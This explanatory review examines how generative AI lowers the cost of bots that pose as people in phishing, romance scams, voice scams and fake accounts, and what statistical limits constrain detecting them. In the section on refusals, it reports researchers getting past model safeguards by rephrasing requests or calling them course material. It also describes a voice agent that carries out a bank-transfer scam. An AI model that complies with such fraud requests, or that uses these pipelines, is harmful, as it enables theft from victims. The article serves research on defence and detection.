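# Generative AI and bots that pass for people: costs, evidence and defences

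## What a bot is and where it needs to pass for a person

A bot is software that acts online through an account, a browser or a phone line. Many bots deceive nobody. They post news headlines, answer customers' questions or pass on weather warnings. Others are worth running only while people or security software mistake them for a person. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, speech, images and video, has made that imitation cheaper and better, and security researchers worry that bots will become impossible to tell from people.

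A social bot runs a social-media account that appears to be a person's. Researchers have never quite agreed on how to define the term. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defines it as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep* (2017) reserves "social" for accounts that imitate people to a large degree, which excludes spam bots that only send masses of messages. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ignores imitation and intent and counts every account that software runs wholly or in part, on the ground that automation, unlike intent, is objective. This definition is the easiest to apply, but it is the least relevant to concerns about bots passing for people because it includes automated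 accounts that fool no one.

A large language model (LLM) learns to write and converse from a large amount of text. ChatGPT runs on one, and multimodal LLMs can also process images. A web agent is an LLM that controls a browser, reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling to complete a task. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, recording or video that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say.

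### Where passing for a person pays

A bot may have to get past people, such as the recipient of an email or someone on a dating app. It may also have to get past automated checks, the software that decides whether a visitor can open an account, log in or buy something. OWASP's *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a catalogue from a software security non-profit, mostly covers attacks that face these automated checks. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles public complaints about internet crime, mostly covers fraud against people.

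| Attack | What it consists of | What passing for a person gains | Has to get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-ups | Opening many accounts for later misuse | Each account enjoys the trust and allowances of a separate customer | Checks |
| Credential stuffing | Trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk to see which still work | The site treats each attempt as a customer logging in | Checks |
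| Ticket scalping | Buying up scarce tickets for resale | More than one customer's share | Checks |
| Phishing | Messages in the name of a company or colleague that ask for money, data or access | The victim hands over what the attacker would otherwise have to break in for | People, after spam filters |
| Vishing | The same by voice call | A familiar or official voice, and little time to check it | People |
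| Romance fraud | A feigned relationship that leads to requests for money | Trust that grows over weeks | People, after sign-up checks |
| Influence operations | Many accounts that push one view | The look of wide, independent support | Both |
| False survey answers | Questionnaires from invented respondents | The fee for each response, or a different result | Both |

Finding and exploiting software flaws is a different use of AI. OWASP's catalogue leaves such attacks out too, because it covers the misuse of functions that work as their designers intended.

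All the attacks in the table predate generative AI. The FBI put reported losses to confidence and romance fraud in 2025 at $929 million, and saw a likely link to AI in $19 million of that, about 2%. This share is hard to interpret because the bureau labels a complaint as AI-related when the complaint refers to AI, and a victim who never suspected software has no reason to mention it. Such figures are therefore more likely to miss convincing imitations than poor ones.

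Some operators may not need software at all. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued a ticket broker, Key Investment Group, over purchases from Ticketmaster. The agency says Ticketmaster checks whether purchases come from verifiable accounts with their own credit cards and internet addresses, and sometimes sends a code to the buyer's phone. The FTC alleges that the broker evaded these checks with thousands of accounts, some of them fictitious, and bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year. For one Taylor Swift concert, 49 accounts allegedly bought 273 tickets under a limit of six per customer. That is an average of fewer than six per account, so someone would have had to connect the accounts to see that anything was wrong.

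The broker denies using bots. Koenig (2026), in *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*, reports that a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and the allegations remain unproven. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one operator poses as many independent users. Bots make such an attack cheaper, but a roomful of staff could also carry it out, because the deception is about how many people there are.

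Bots can also fool other programs by posing as a crowd of people. Ferrara and colleagues describe a campaign in which bots faked a sustained discussion about a technology company called Cynk. Automatic trading programs detected the discussion and bought the shares heavily. The company's market value rose 200-fold, to $5 billion, before analysts recognised what had happened and trading stopped.

### What there is to examine

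Whether a moderator is reading a profile or a program is screening log-ins, the only evidence available is what the visitor says, how they behave, and who vouches for them.

To pass for a person, a bot may need to use convincing wording, tone and subject matter, and on a call, a convincing voice. It may also need to behave like a person in when it posts, how long it waits between posts and how fast it types. Websites also use fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor from technical traits of the connection and browser, or from typing, scrolling and mouse movement. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, requires the visitor to produce some behaviour on demand.

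Vouching is perhaps the least obvious of these. On a social network, friends vouch for an account. SybilRank, a detection system that Ferrara and colleagues describe, assumes that fake accounts have few links to real users and many to one another, and it looks for clusters that fit this pattern. The assumption holds only if real users turn strangers away. In a large infiltration experiment on Facebook, over 20% of real users accepted friend requests from anybody, and over 60% accepted when they had at least one contact in common with the stranger. Phone companies and banks also vouch for users, in effect, when a site asks for a phone number or a card. Cards are harder to get than friend connections, although if the FTC is right, a determined business can get thousands of them.

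### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots and 900 are people. A detector flags 80 of the bots and 18 of the people. Its detection rate, the share of bots it catches, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of people it wrongly flags, is 18 out of 900, or 2%. The same detector on a stricter setting will usually catch more bots and flag more people. (What share of the flagged accounts are people is a further matter, and depends on how common bots are.)

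A single accuracy figure can hide both rates. A detector that flagged nobody on this platform would be right about 900 accounts in 1,000, so it would be 90% accurate but would catch no bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, cites work that reports detection accuracy above 98% and other work in which up to 29.6% of LLM-enhanced bots escaped detection. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different test settings and measure different things.

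Ferrara and colleagues called false alarms the worst type of error, because a service would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer. Xiong and colleagues pointed out that missed bots let harm grow and false alarms erode trust. The harm from a false alarm must depend largely on what the platform does next. A platform can tolerate many more false alarms if it only asks the customer to type in a code from a phone than if it closes the account.

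Both rates also depend on what the evaluator counts as a bot. Some accounts are "cyborgs", which software runs until a person steps in. If 9 of the 18 people in the example are cyborgs and the evaluator counts them as bots, 9 false alarms remain among 891 people, and the false-alarm rate drops from 2% to about 1% although the detector has not changed. Cresci and colleagues, some of whom build detectors themselves, accuse two critics of the field, Gallwitz and Kreil, of counting automated newswire accounts as human when they checked one detector, and so recording its correct detections as errors. This seems a fair criticism of the test, but it does little to show whether bots pass for people, because a tool that flags a newswire has found automation without deceit.

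### What used to give bots away

For years, a bot's own words were often enough to expose it. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes how scripted bots followed fixed grammars, repeated phrases, kept to one topic and rarely responded to what others said. A single post could go unnoticed in a busy feed, but a quick look through the account's history exposed the bot. Bots' behaviour also exposed them. In 2011, a team under James Caverlee at Texas A&M University set up Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish, expecting that no human would be interested. Many accounts followed them anyway, and thousands of these proved to be bots that had been following accounts indiscriminately to expand their social circles.

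Operators had started to fix these faults well before ChatGPT. By 2014, Ferrara and colleagues were describing bots that filled their profiles with material from the web, posted at the times of day a person would, and answered questions. Some copied a particular user's habits and wrote to that user's friends. But much of what bots posted in those years was prewritten or repeated from other accounts.

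About half a year after ChatGPT's release, Ferrara (2023) argued in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* that LLMs would remove the remaining signs of a bot in its language. According to the paper, early detectors looked for very frequent posting, repetitive content, and new accounts that followed many others but had few followers. An LLM writes fluent, varied text that fits the conversation, so Ferrara wrote that a detector that relies on wording "might struggle".

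This viewpoint paper reported no new experiment. It relied on earlier work, including a 2019 study in which, by Ferrara's account, even expert annotators found it hard to tell the output of GPT-2, a much weaker forerunner of ChatGPT, from human writing. Ferrara presumed that later models had narrowed the gap further. There was little field evidence at the time. *Anatomy of an AI-powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), which described a Twitter botnet that appeared to use ChatGPT, called the evidence of malicious use until then largely anecdotal.

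The argument has held up on wording, since any LLM now writes fluent prose by default. But it covers only what an account says, and better writing does not by itself give a bot more natural posting hours or real friends. Ferrara therefore advised looking for signs of coordination in networks and behaviour, across several platforms at once.

### Indistinguishable to whom

The claim that a bot is indistinguishable from a person is incomplete unless it specifies who is judging, what evidence they have and how long they get. In a study by Doshi and colleagues, for example, college students failed to identify bots in 20-minute discussions on a private server of Mastodon, a social network much like Twitter. The bots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM from OpenAI. The students joined sessions that typically included five bots and five members of the research team, and everyone discussed an invented ballot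 measure that would ban social-media accounts for children under 13.

The bots passed for people among students who saw their short posts over 20 minutes. The researchers had their own team members post only true statements in favour of the measure and the bots post only falsehoods against it, so anyone who knew this could have told the two apart by reading one post from each. Whoever ran the server could probably also have seen that the bots posted through Mastodon's programming interface. A bot in a romance fraud, by contrast, has to keep its story consistent for weeks with someone who may ask to meet.

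Who judges a profile can matter even when the evidence is the same. In a study that Ferrara and colleagues summarise, experts and hired online workers tried to pick out fake profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren. The average hired worker did not do well alone, and the workers caught fewer fakes over time. When several of them voted on each profile, the majority almost never labelled a real person's profile as fake.

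More evidence can also expose a good imitation. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements do not match the voice, and the sounds of coughs and sneezes do not match the video. On the phone, the interviewer would have only the voice to judge by and could not notice these mismatches.

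## What generative models save the maker of a human-like bot

An operator has to imitate more of a person when the target can check more. An email needs only words. A month of courtship needs photographs, perhaps a video call, and a character who remembers yesterday's conversation. A program that poses as a bank's customer has to navigate the bank's website. Operators could do all of this before generative AI, mostly by paying or forcing people to do the work. The savings from a model depend on which part of that work it replaces and how much those people cost.

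### Messages fitted to the target

Fraudsters used to choose between sending everyone the same message and researching each victim by hand. Spear phishing, which targets a particular person or small group, generally works better than generic phishing, but somebody has to look up the victim and write the message.

An LLM can write the bot's messages in place of its maker. It computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the message is complete. The probabilities depend on the preceding text, so if the model's input includes someone's recent posts, the message can mention that person's holiday or choir. A multimodal model can also use the photographs in those posts.

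Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, tested how much material a model needs to personalise a phishing email. They collected 3,268 public posts by 200 Instagram users and had a model describe the pictures. Five LLMs then wrote 17,916 emails, each applying a standard deception, such as a prize or a false alarm, to something in the target's life. New posts added little information after about the tenth, and the researchers concluded that 10 to 15 posts per person are enough. Each email typically used one or two details from the target's account, and the model made up the other names, organisations and events.

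The researchers put the cost of generating an email at $0.002 to $0.004, but their token counts suggest about $0.012. GPT-4 took in about 553 tokens per email and produced about 208, at quoted prices of $10 per million tokens in and $30 per million out. Neither estimate includes the cost of collecting the posts or delivering the email. A person who spent ten minutes on the same job at $12 an hour would cost $2, well over 100 times the higher estimate.

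The emails also seem good enough to use. Three LLM judges rated 75% to 92% of them as personalised, depending on the model that wrote them, against 8.6% of 3,937 real spear-phishing emails reported to APWG, an industry group that fights phishing. The 8.6% figure is odd, because LLM judges had earlier picked out those 3,937 emails as targeted and personalised. A test with 70 online participants is more informative. On a five-point scale of suspiciousness, they gave the generated emails 2.75 on average, harmless office emails about 3 and the real phishing emails 4.44. But none of the participants was the person an email had been written for, and they saw only screenshots with the links removed, so the ratings don't show how many targets would click.

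### A persona that remembers

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which scammers feign a relationship to draw the victim into a fake investment. Most of the interviewees were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff made first contact with victims or built up their trust, almost entirely by text. They worked from scripts and ready-made characters. One survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the scammers chose because most men would not ask much about it.

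Scripted text work of this kind suits an LLM, but the model retains nothing between requests. For a character to remember a conversation, software has to store it and send the relevant parts again with every request. Gressel and colleagues built such an agent for an experiment with week-long chats. Each day its input began with the character's backstory, aims and agenda for the day, followed by a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. Other parts of the program paced the replies, kept the character offline at night and restarted lapsed conversations.

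All this resending costs money because providers charge by the token. If each request carries 3,000 tokens and the character sends 50 short replies a day, the cost is about $1.60 a day per victim at the prices Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues quote. A compound worker may handle dozens of conversations at once, so replacing one who handles 30 would cost about $47 a day. These numbers are rough, but they make it believable that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, as insiders told Gressel and colleagues.

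The compounds used LLMs anyway. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish drafts and suggest replies, which a worker then pasted into the chat. A minority described trials in which one operator used a model to keep several conversations going at once. The researchers heard of no fully automated scam. At that point the models reduced the need for skill more than the need for labour, since a worker could court someone in Portuguese or Arabic without knowing the language.

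### Faces and voices

A fake profile used to need somebody else's photographs, and a match who became suspicious could sometimes trace them to their owner with a reverse image search. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description, until they have a picture that fits. There is no original photograph of the resulting face for a search to find. Some of these models run on a home computer with a good graphics card, where each extra picture costs little more than the electricity. Keeping the same face throughout an album takes more effort because the operator has to supply reference pictures, but the expense is still small compared with the $70 to $100 that scammers pay for the identity documents behind a profile.

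Phone fraud used to need a human caller for every call. A speech synthesis model turns text into spoken audio. To clone a voice, the operator also supplies a recording of the speaker, and the model reproduces its pitch, timbre and accent in the new words. A bot that converses also needs one component to transcribe what the other person says and another to compose the answer.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes such a chain, built from commercial services. Google's software transcribed the victim's speech, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reply and ElevenLabs' software spoke it in a stock voice rather than a cloned one. The system made scam calls to 240 paid participants who played employees of an invented company. A call lasted 109 seconds on average and cost about $0.39. Voice synthesis accounted for 72% of that cost and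 the LLM for only about 6.5 cents. The system also paused for up to about two seconds before most replies, which participants noticed.

The researchers divided the cost of each call by the success rate to get the cost of a successful call. Of the participants who received no warning, 77% gave away the secret information, so each success cost $0.50. With the strongest warning, 33% gave it away, and each success cost $1.16. The participants' secrets were invented, so real victims may well be more careful. If one real call in 100 succeeded, each success would cost $39.

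Live video has changed the work least, because someone still has to sit in front of the camera and talk. Face-swapping software tracks that person's expression and head position and redraws each frame with a different face. Romance scammers have used stand-ins for the rare video call, and insiders now describe short "verification" calls with a swapped face as routine. The operator no longer has to find someone with the right looks, but still has to pay for someone's time.

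### Operating a browser

Bots filled in web forms long before LLMs, but a programmer had to specify every field and button in advance, and the script could fail when the site changed. A web agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and the text or a picture of the current page, and it outputs an action such as a click. Software carries out the action and gives the model the resulting page. If a click has no effect, the model receives the unchanged page and can output a different action.

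Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, connected a voice version of GPT-4o to a browser and tried five common scams five times each. One of the researchers played a victim who believed everything. They counted a run as a success only if it reached its goal on a real website, such as moving money out of a Bank of America account, and 9 of the 25 runs succeeded. A successful bank transfer took 26 actions over a call of about three minutes. The agent logged in with the password the victim gave it, asked for the code sent to the victim's phone, and made the transfer, retrying several steps that failed.

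Successful runs cost between $0.12, for a cryptocurrency transfer, and $2.51, for the bank transfer, with an average below $0.75. Most of the $2.51 went on the text of the bank's web pages, so operating the site cost more than talking to the victim. These averages leave out failed runs, and only one bank transfer in five worked. If a failure costs as much as a success, a completed bank transfer costs about $12.50, and the average success across all five scams costs about $1.80. Failed runs that ended early would have cost less, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. Persuading a sceptical victim, which Fang and colleagues did not study, would add to the cost, as would solving any CAPTCHAs.

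### When a target becomes worth attacking

A simple formula shows what these savings do to an attacker's choice of victims:

expected profit = N(pqv − c) − F

N is the number of targets, p the chance that a target responds, q the chance that a response leads to a payment, and v the value of a payment. The cost per target is c, and F is the setup cost, which does not depend on N.

In an example with invented numbers, a fraudster spends $300 on set-up and has 10,000 targets. Of these, 5% respond, and 2% of those who respond pay, so one target in 1,000 pays. A personal message costs $2 per target if a person writes it and 2 cents if a model does, including a small amount for sending it.

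| Value of a payment (v) | Profit with handwritten messages (c = $2) | Profit with model-written messages (c = $0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$20,200 | −$400 |
| $100 | −$19,300 | $500 |
| $5,000 | $29,700 | $49,500 |

Ignoring the set-up cost, an attack breaks even when v equals c/(pq), which is $2,000 for handwritten messages and $20 for the model's. Victims who can pay $5,000 were already profitable to target with handwritten messages, and the model makes them more so. The model also makes it profitable to target victims who can pay only $100, which it wasn't with handwritten messages.

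People with $100 to lose received phishing before, but it was generic. If a generic message costs a tenth of a cent and is ten times less likely to work than a personalised one, it earns 0.9 cents per $100 target, against 8 cents for the personalised one. On these assumptions, the cheap model exposes these people to the better-made fraud that only wealthier victims used to get.

The cost per target also includes whatever happens after the first reply. If 5% of targets respond and each conversation takes $40 of labour, that adds $2 to c. If a model holds each conversation for $4, that adds 20 cents. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers in scam compounds drop people who have limited means, reply rarely or keep having doubts, because building trust takes so much time. Cheaper conversations give them less reason to drop anyone.

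Some kinds of fraud were already cheap to set up. One trafficked worker had heard that a ready-made copy of an investment website, with its source code, sold for a little over $200 on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) tested 40 coding agents (LLMs that write and run programs) on copying a website from a picture. No agent took more than about 15 minutes or cost more than $1.70. But 16 never produced a usable page, and only four, all running on OpenAI models, came near the most accurate copy. Even a perfect copy would save this fraudster about $200, or 2 cents per target.

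The formula treats p and q as fixed, but they won't stay fixed for long if everybody sends better messages. Spam filters change and people grow wary, and either would lower the chance of a response.

### How fast the price is falling

Most of the prices above are for 2024 models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost $0.30 per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

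The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and exam questions are an even poorer guide to what it costs a fraudster.

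For emails, further price falls hardly matter, even at the fast rate. If c in the example falls from 2 cents to 0.2 cents, the profit on a $100 target rises only from 8 cents to 9.8 cents, and making the text free would add another 0.2 cents. Price falls would save much more on long conversations. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the $47 a day for replacing a compound worker would drop below $4 within a year. That could overturn what the insiders said about trafficked labour, depending on what a compound spends on food, guards and protection from the authorities. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation because access to models is getting cheaper and because police raids make a building full of captive workers a liability.

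The cost of phone calls is harder to project because the benchmarks do not measure speech. If the LLM's share of the $0.39 call had become 13 times cheaper and the other costs had stayed the same, the call would still cost over $0.30.

### What still costs money

Model providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter what customers send. These safeguards did little to hinder the researchers in the experiments above. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tried 1,750 variants of a request for phishing emails, and GPT-4 produced the emails for 82% of them. Malloy and Tegawende presented their request as material for a cybersecurity course, and none of the 40 agents refused it. A provider that monitors an account for weeks could notice more than it would in these short tests, and could close the account.

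Better filters might make such bots harder to build. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues ran the 1,750 requests through three openly available safety filters, which caught between 0% and 19% with their default settings. When the researchers added a written description of this kind of attack, the same filters caught between 84% and 96%. The higher rates probably overstate how well the filters work, since the description listed the steps from which the researchers had built their requests.

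An operator can also run an open model, which anyone can download, instead of using a provider. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models overall. Using an open model has meant some loss of quality. In the spear-phishing study, the judges found the sender credible in 57% to 59% of the emails from the two open models, and in 78% to 88% of those from the three commercial ones.

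People still do the work of getting the money. In the Myanmar division, the 13% of staff who did not chat with victims included managers, technicians, launderers and the senior operators who persuaded victims to pay. Insiders considered that persuasion too important to leave to software. The launderers' cut reduces v in the formula.

Accounts, phone numbers and internet addresses are also hard to generate. Figueiredo and colleagues rented a US phone number for $1.15 a month, a negligible amount when spread over a hundred or more calls. Website operators notice when many accounts connect from one internet address, so anyone posing as a crowd has to rent many addresses, preferably from home connections. A fake person's profile may also need the $70 identity.

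An operator buys these things per account, so the amount they add to the cost of each target depends on how long the account survives. If a $70 identity lasts for 5,000 targets, it adds 1.4 cents to each. If the platform closes the account after 500, it adds 14 cents, which raises c in the example from 2 cents to 16. The fraudster then loses an average of 6 cents per target when a victim is worth $100, and the break-even value of a victim rises from $20 to $160. For this fraudster, an account's lifespan already matters far more than any further fall in the price of text. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues likewise expect the attacker's main difficulty to shift from writing messages to getting them delivered.

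## Theoretical limits on telling bots from people

How long a bot's account survives depends on how soon the platform can tell that no person runs it. Several mathematical results show limits on how well any detector can tell bots from people. Most start from a measure of how much machine output differs from human output.

### Total variation distance

Suppose 12% of a bot's posts contain a certain phrase and 2% of people's posts do, a gap of 10 percentage points. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest such gap for any property a text can have. It is 0 when the bot produces each possible text at the same rate as people do, and 1 when no text could come from both.

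The total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is the largest possible difference between how often a machine's texts have some property and how often people's texts have it. Being flagged by a detector is one such property, so a detection rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.1 and a platform tolerates 1% false alarms, no detector will catch more than 11% of the machine's texts.

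Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, a common score for detectors. A detector usually gives each text a number, and the platform chooses the cut-off above which it flags. Each cut-off produces one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting the first against the second for every cut-off gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. It equals the chance that a random machine text gets a higher number than a random human text, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The limit is

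AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, this gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than a coin toss, and for a TV of 0.2 it gives 0.68. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts needs a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two sources of text, but it implies that detection will keep getting harder only if better models lower the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues found that TV fell as models improved, both in artificial three-token sequences and in the GPT-2 family. Real text has far too many possible sequences to count, so for GPT-2 they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. The real TV may have been much higher than their estimates, because grouping tokens can hide differences but can't create them.

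Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, offer some theoretical support for the assumption. They proved that training a large enough model to predict the next token produces text that no detector below a chosen size, examining a limited stretch at a time, can tell from the training data. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than current LLMs use, and assumes that training finds the best network of its size. It also compares the model's text only with its training data, so it does not cover a romance-scam bot, which has to write what its operator needs in the voice of one particular person.

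### One comment and a long history

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied within weeks, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), that a platform rarely has to judge an account by one text. They showed that enough samples from the same source will show whether it is a person or a machine, unless the human and machine distributions of text are identical.

Suppose half of human posts and 60% of a bot's posts have some feature, and nothing else tells them apart. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.1. A single post is almost no help in identifying the bot, but among 500 posts, a person will have about 250 with the feature and the bot about 300, and chance typically moves either count by only about 11. A cut-off at 275 misclassifies roughly 1% of people and 1% of bots.

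The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV². By the paper's formula, reaching an AUROC of 0.99 takes several hundred posts at a TV of 0.1 and tens of thousands at 0.01. An account that posts ten times a day would take under two months to produce the first number and well over a decade to produce the second. Detection at a very small TV is therefore possible mainly in theory. In an experiment with text from GPT-2, judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

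But a platform that combines many posts has to keep false alarms from accumulating. If it bans an account as soon as any one post looks machine-written, and each human post has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will ban 63% of people by their hundredth post. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) avoids this with a running bet. The program starts with one unit of play money. For each new post, it bets on the difference between the post's score from an ordinary text detector and the score of a random human text. If the two sources have the same average score, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the account keeps posting. On news stories written by LLMs, the best versions flagged the source after about 100 texts when the researchers chose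 the settings with full knowledge of the data. Versions that had to estimate their settings typically took about 300.

The main results of both papers assume that each post is an independent draw from one unchanging source. Ten replies in one argument contain less evidence than ten posts on separate days, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence raises the number of posts required. An operator can also switch models, write some posts by hand or abandon each account after a week. Abandoning accounts keeps every history short, but the operator must pay for new accounts more often.

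### People who write like the machine

The 2023 results also treat human writing as a single known distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) drops that assumption for university essays, where the examiner doesn't know how each student writes. If a student's writing is within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of the machine's, a detector that catches 80% of machine essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of that student's own essays. If one student in ten writes this much like the machine, those students alone bring the overall false-alarm rate to at least 7.5%.

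The figures are illustrative, since the real overlap is unknown, but the limit would hold even if models never improved again. More text from the same person doesn't necessarily help. Chen and Wang's method allows a margin for differences between human writers, but given enough text it will also flag, with great confidence, a real person whose average score falls outside that margin.

Garland suggests comparing students' work with their earlier work. A platform could similarly compare new posts with older ones to detect when someone has taken over a real user's account. This wouldn't work for a fake account, because the bot wrote its whole history.

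### Accounts that act together

A campaign can spread its posts over many accounts, but a platform that knows which accounts belong together can still analyse their posts as one sample. For example, a hundred accounts that run on the same model and post five comments each provide a sample of 500 comments.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out when timing can reveal a coordinated group of accounts. They score each pair of accounts on how closely their actions, such as sharing the same links, coincide beyond what chance would explain. Unrelated pairs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. By their formulas, a fast test can detect a group of 20 among 10,000 accounts if the group's pairs average at least about 5.3, and a group of 200 if they average at least about 0.36. Below about 0.8 for the small group and 0.2 for the large one,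 no test is reliable, however much computing it uses. Large campaigns are therefore much easier to detect than small ones. Identifying a group's members is harder than detecting that the group exists.

Combining several kinds of evidence, such as links, hashtags and replies, also lowers the score needed. With M independent and equally strong kinds, it falls by a factor of √M, so four kinds would halve it. The gain was smaller on 26 known influence operations, where pairs of accounts that overlapped at all did so in an average of only 1.34 of the seven kinds of action covered.

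The theory treats the scores of different pairs as independent, but real users break this assumption whenever they react to the same news. Iannucci and colleagues found unusually dense clusters in nearly all their data, whether or not the cluster was the operation, so a cluster alone is poor evidence of an operation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) expects operators to train bots to copy the timing of real grassroots campaigns, which may make detection harder. Even a correctly identified group may be human staff rather than bots.

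### When bots are rare

These theorems cannot show whether the bots now in use are detectable, because the limits they give depend on the total variation distance or the average score, and both are unknown for a working scam bot. They also do not account for how common bots are, which can matter more than the quality of the detector.

Suppose a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and a platform runs it on a million accounts.

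| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The detector is the same in both rows, and its AUROC would be about 0.95 or higher in each. When bots are rare, the people wrongly flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate far outnumber the bots. For 83% of its flags to be correct in the second row, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, roughly 50 times lower.

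Security researchers use the term base-rate fallacy for judging a detector by, say, its 1% false-positive rate while ignoring how rare its targets are. Better tools have not removed the problem. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false-positive rates had fallen about tenfold in nearly twenty years, but the volume of network data had grown by much more. The 1% rate also has to hold for the platform's actual users. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing detectors on people who post as often as bots do, because randomly chosen users make the task too easy.

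A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Running another detector with the same two rates on the 10,890 flagged accounts in the second row would leave about 810 bots and 100 people, so 89% would be bots. But if both detectors read the same posts, a person who writes like a machine will probably fail both. Asking for a code from a phone would be a better second check.

The calculation needs the share of bots as an input, but that share is often what researchers want to find out. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call it circular to estimate the share with Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts. One of its scores was based on the assumption that roughly half of all accounts were bots, and another on the assumption that 15% were. Researchers who know both error rates can avoid this circularity by calculating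 the share from the number of flagged accounts, but the rates have to be extremely accurate. If the false-alarm rate in the second row were really 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimated share of bots would be 0.21%, about twice the true figure.

### Tests of ability

A CAPTCHA instead asks for something that only people can do. *Personhood credentials* (2024), which proposes digital proofs that a user is a real person, notes that the first CAPTCHAs were puzzles too hard for the bots of the time. A website can judge a visitor only by the answers, timings and mouse movements it receives. Once software can produce all of these as people do, the total variation distance between software's responses and people's is zero, and any pass mark admits software as often as it admits people.

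Harder puzzles help only while people remain better at them than machines. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes websites that kept raising the difficulty until people often struggled as much as the machines. New kinds of puzzle can restore people's advantage for a while. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) reviews some that rely on common sense, but also notes that people's CAPTCHA answers are used to improve AI systems' pattern recognition.

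A fast response can show that a visitor is a machine, but a slow one cannot prove that the visitor is human, because software can wait. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a test to confirm that a visitor is an AI agent, using tasks that people can do, but not within the time limit.

The argument assumes that the machine matches people in everything the website records, but it cannot show that any existing bot does. A bot may solve the puzzle perfectly and still move the mouse in a way no person would. Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would not keep bots out. *Personhood credentials* points out that a script can hire human solvers for fractions of a cent per CAPTCHA, so a correct answer shows at most that a person helped.

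That leaves cost, physical presence and vouching as ways to tell people from bots. A cost limits how many accounts an operator can afford, whether people or bots run them. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes CAPTCHAs as demanding evidence of human participation that bots cannot cheaply reproduce. Half a cent per puzzle is negligible for a fraudster who solves one puzzle per account and sends 500 messages from each, but it would add 25% to the cost of a 2-cent message if every message needed a puzzle. Physical presence works because a person can be in only one place at a time and someone there can see them. Vouching passes on the result of an earlier check by someone else, such as a bank that once saw the person's passport.

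### Proving that two accounts are two people

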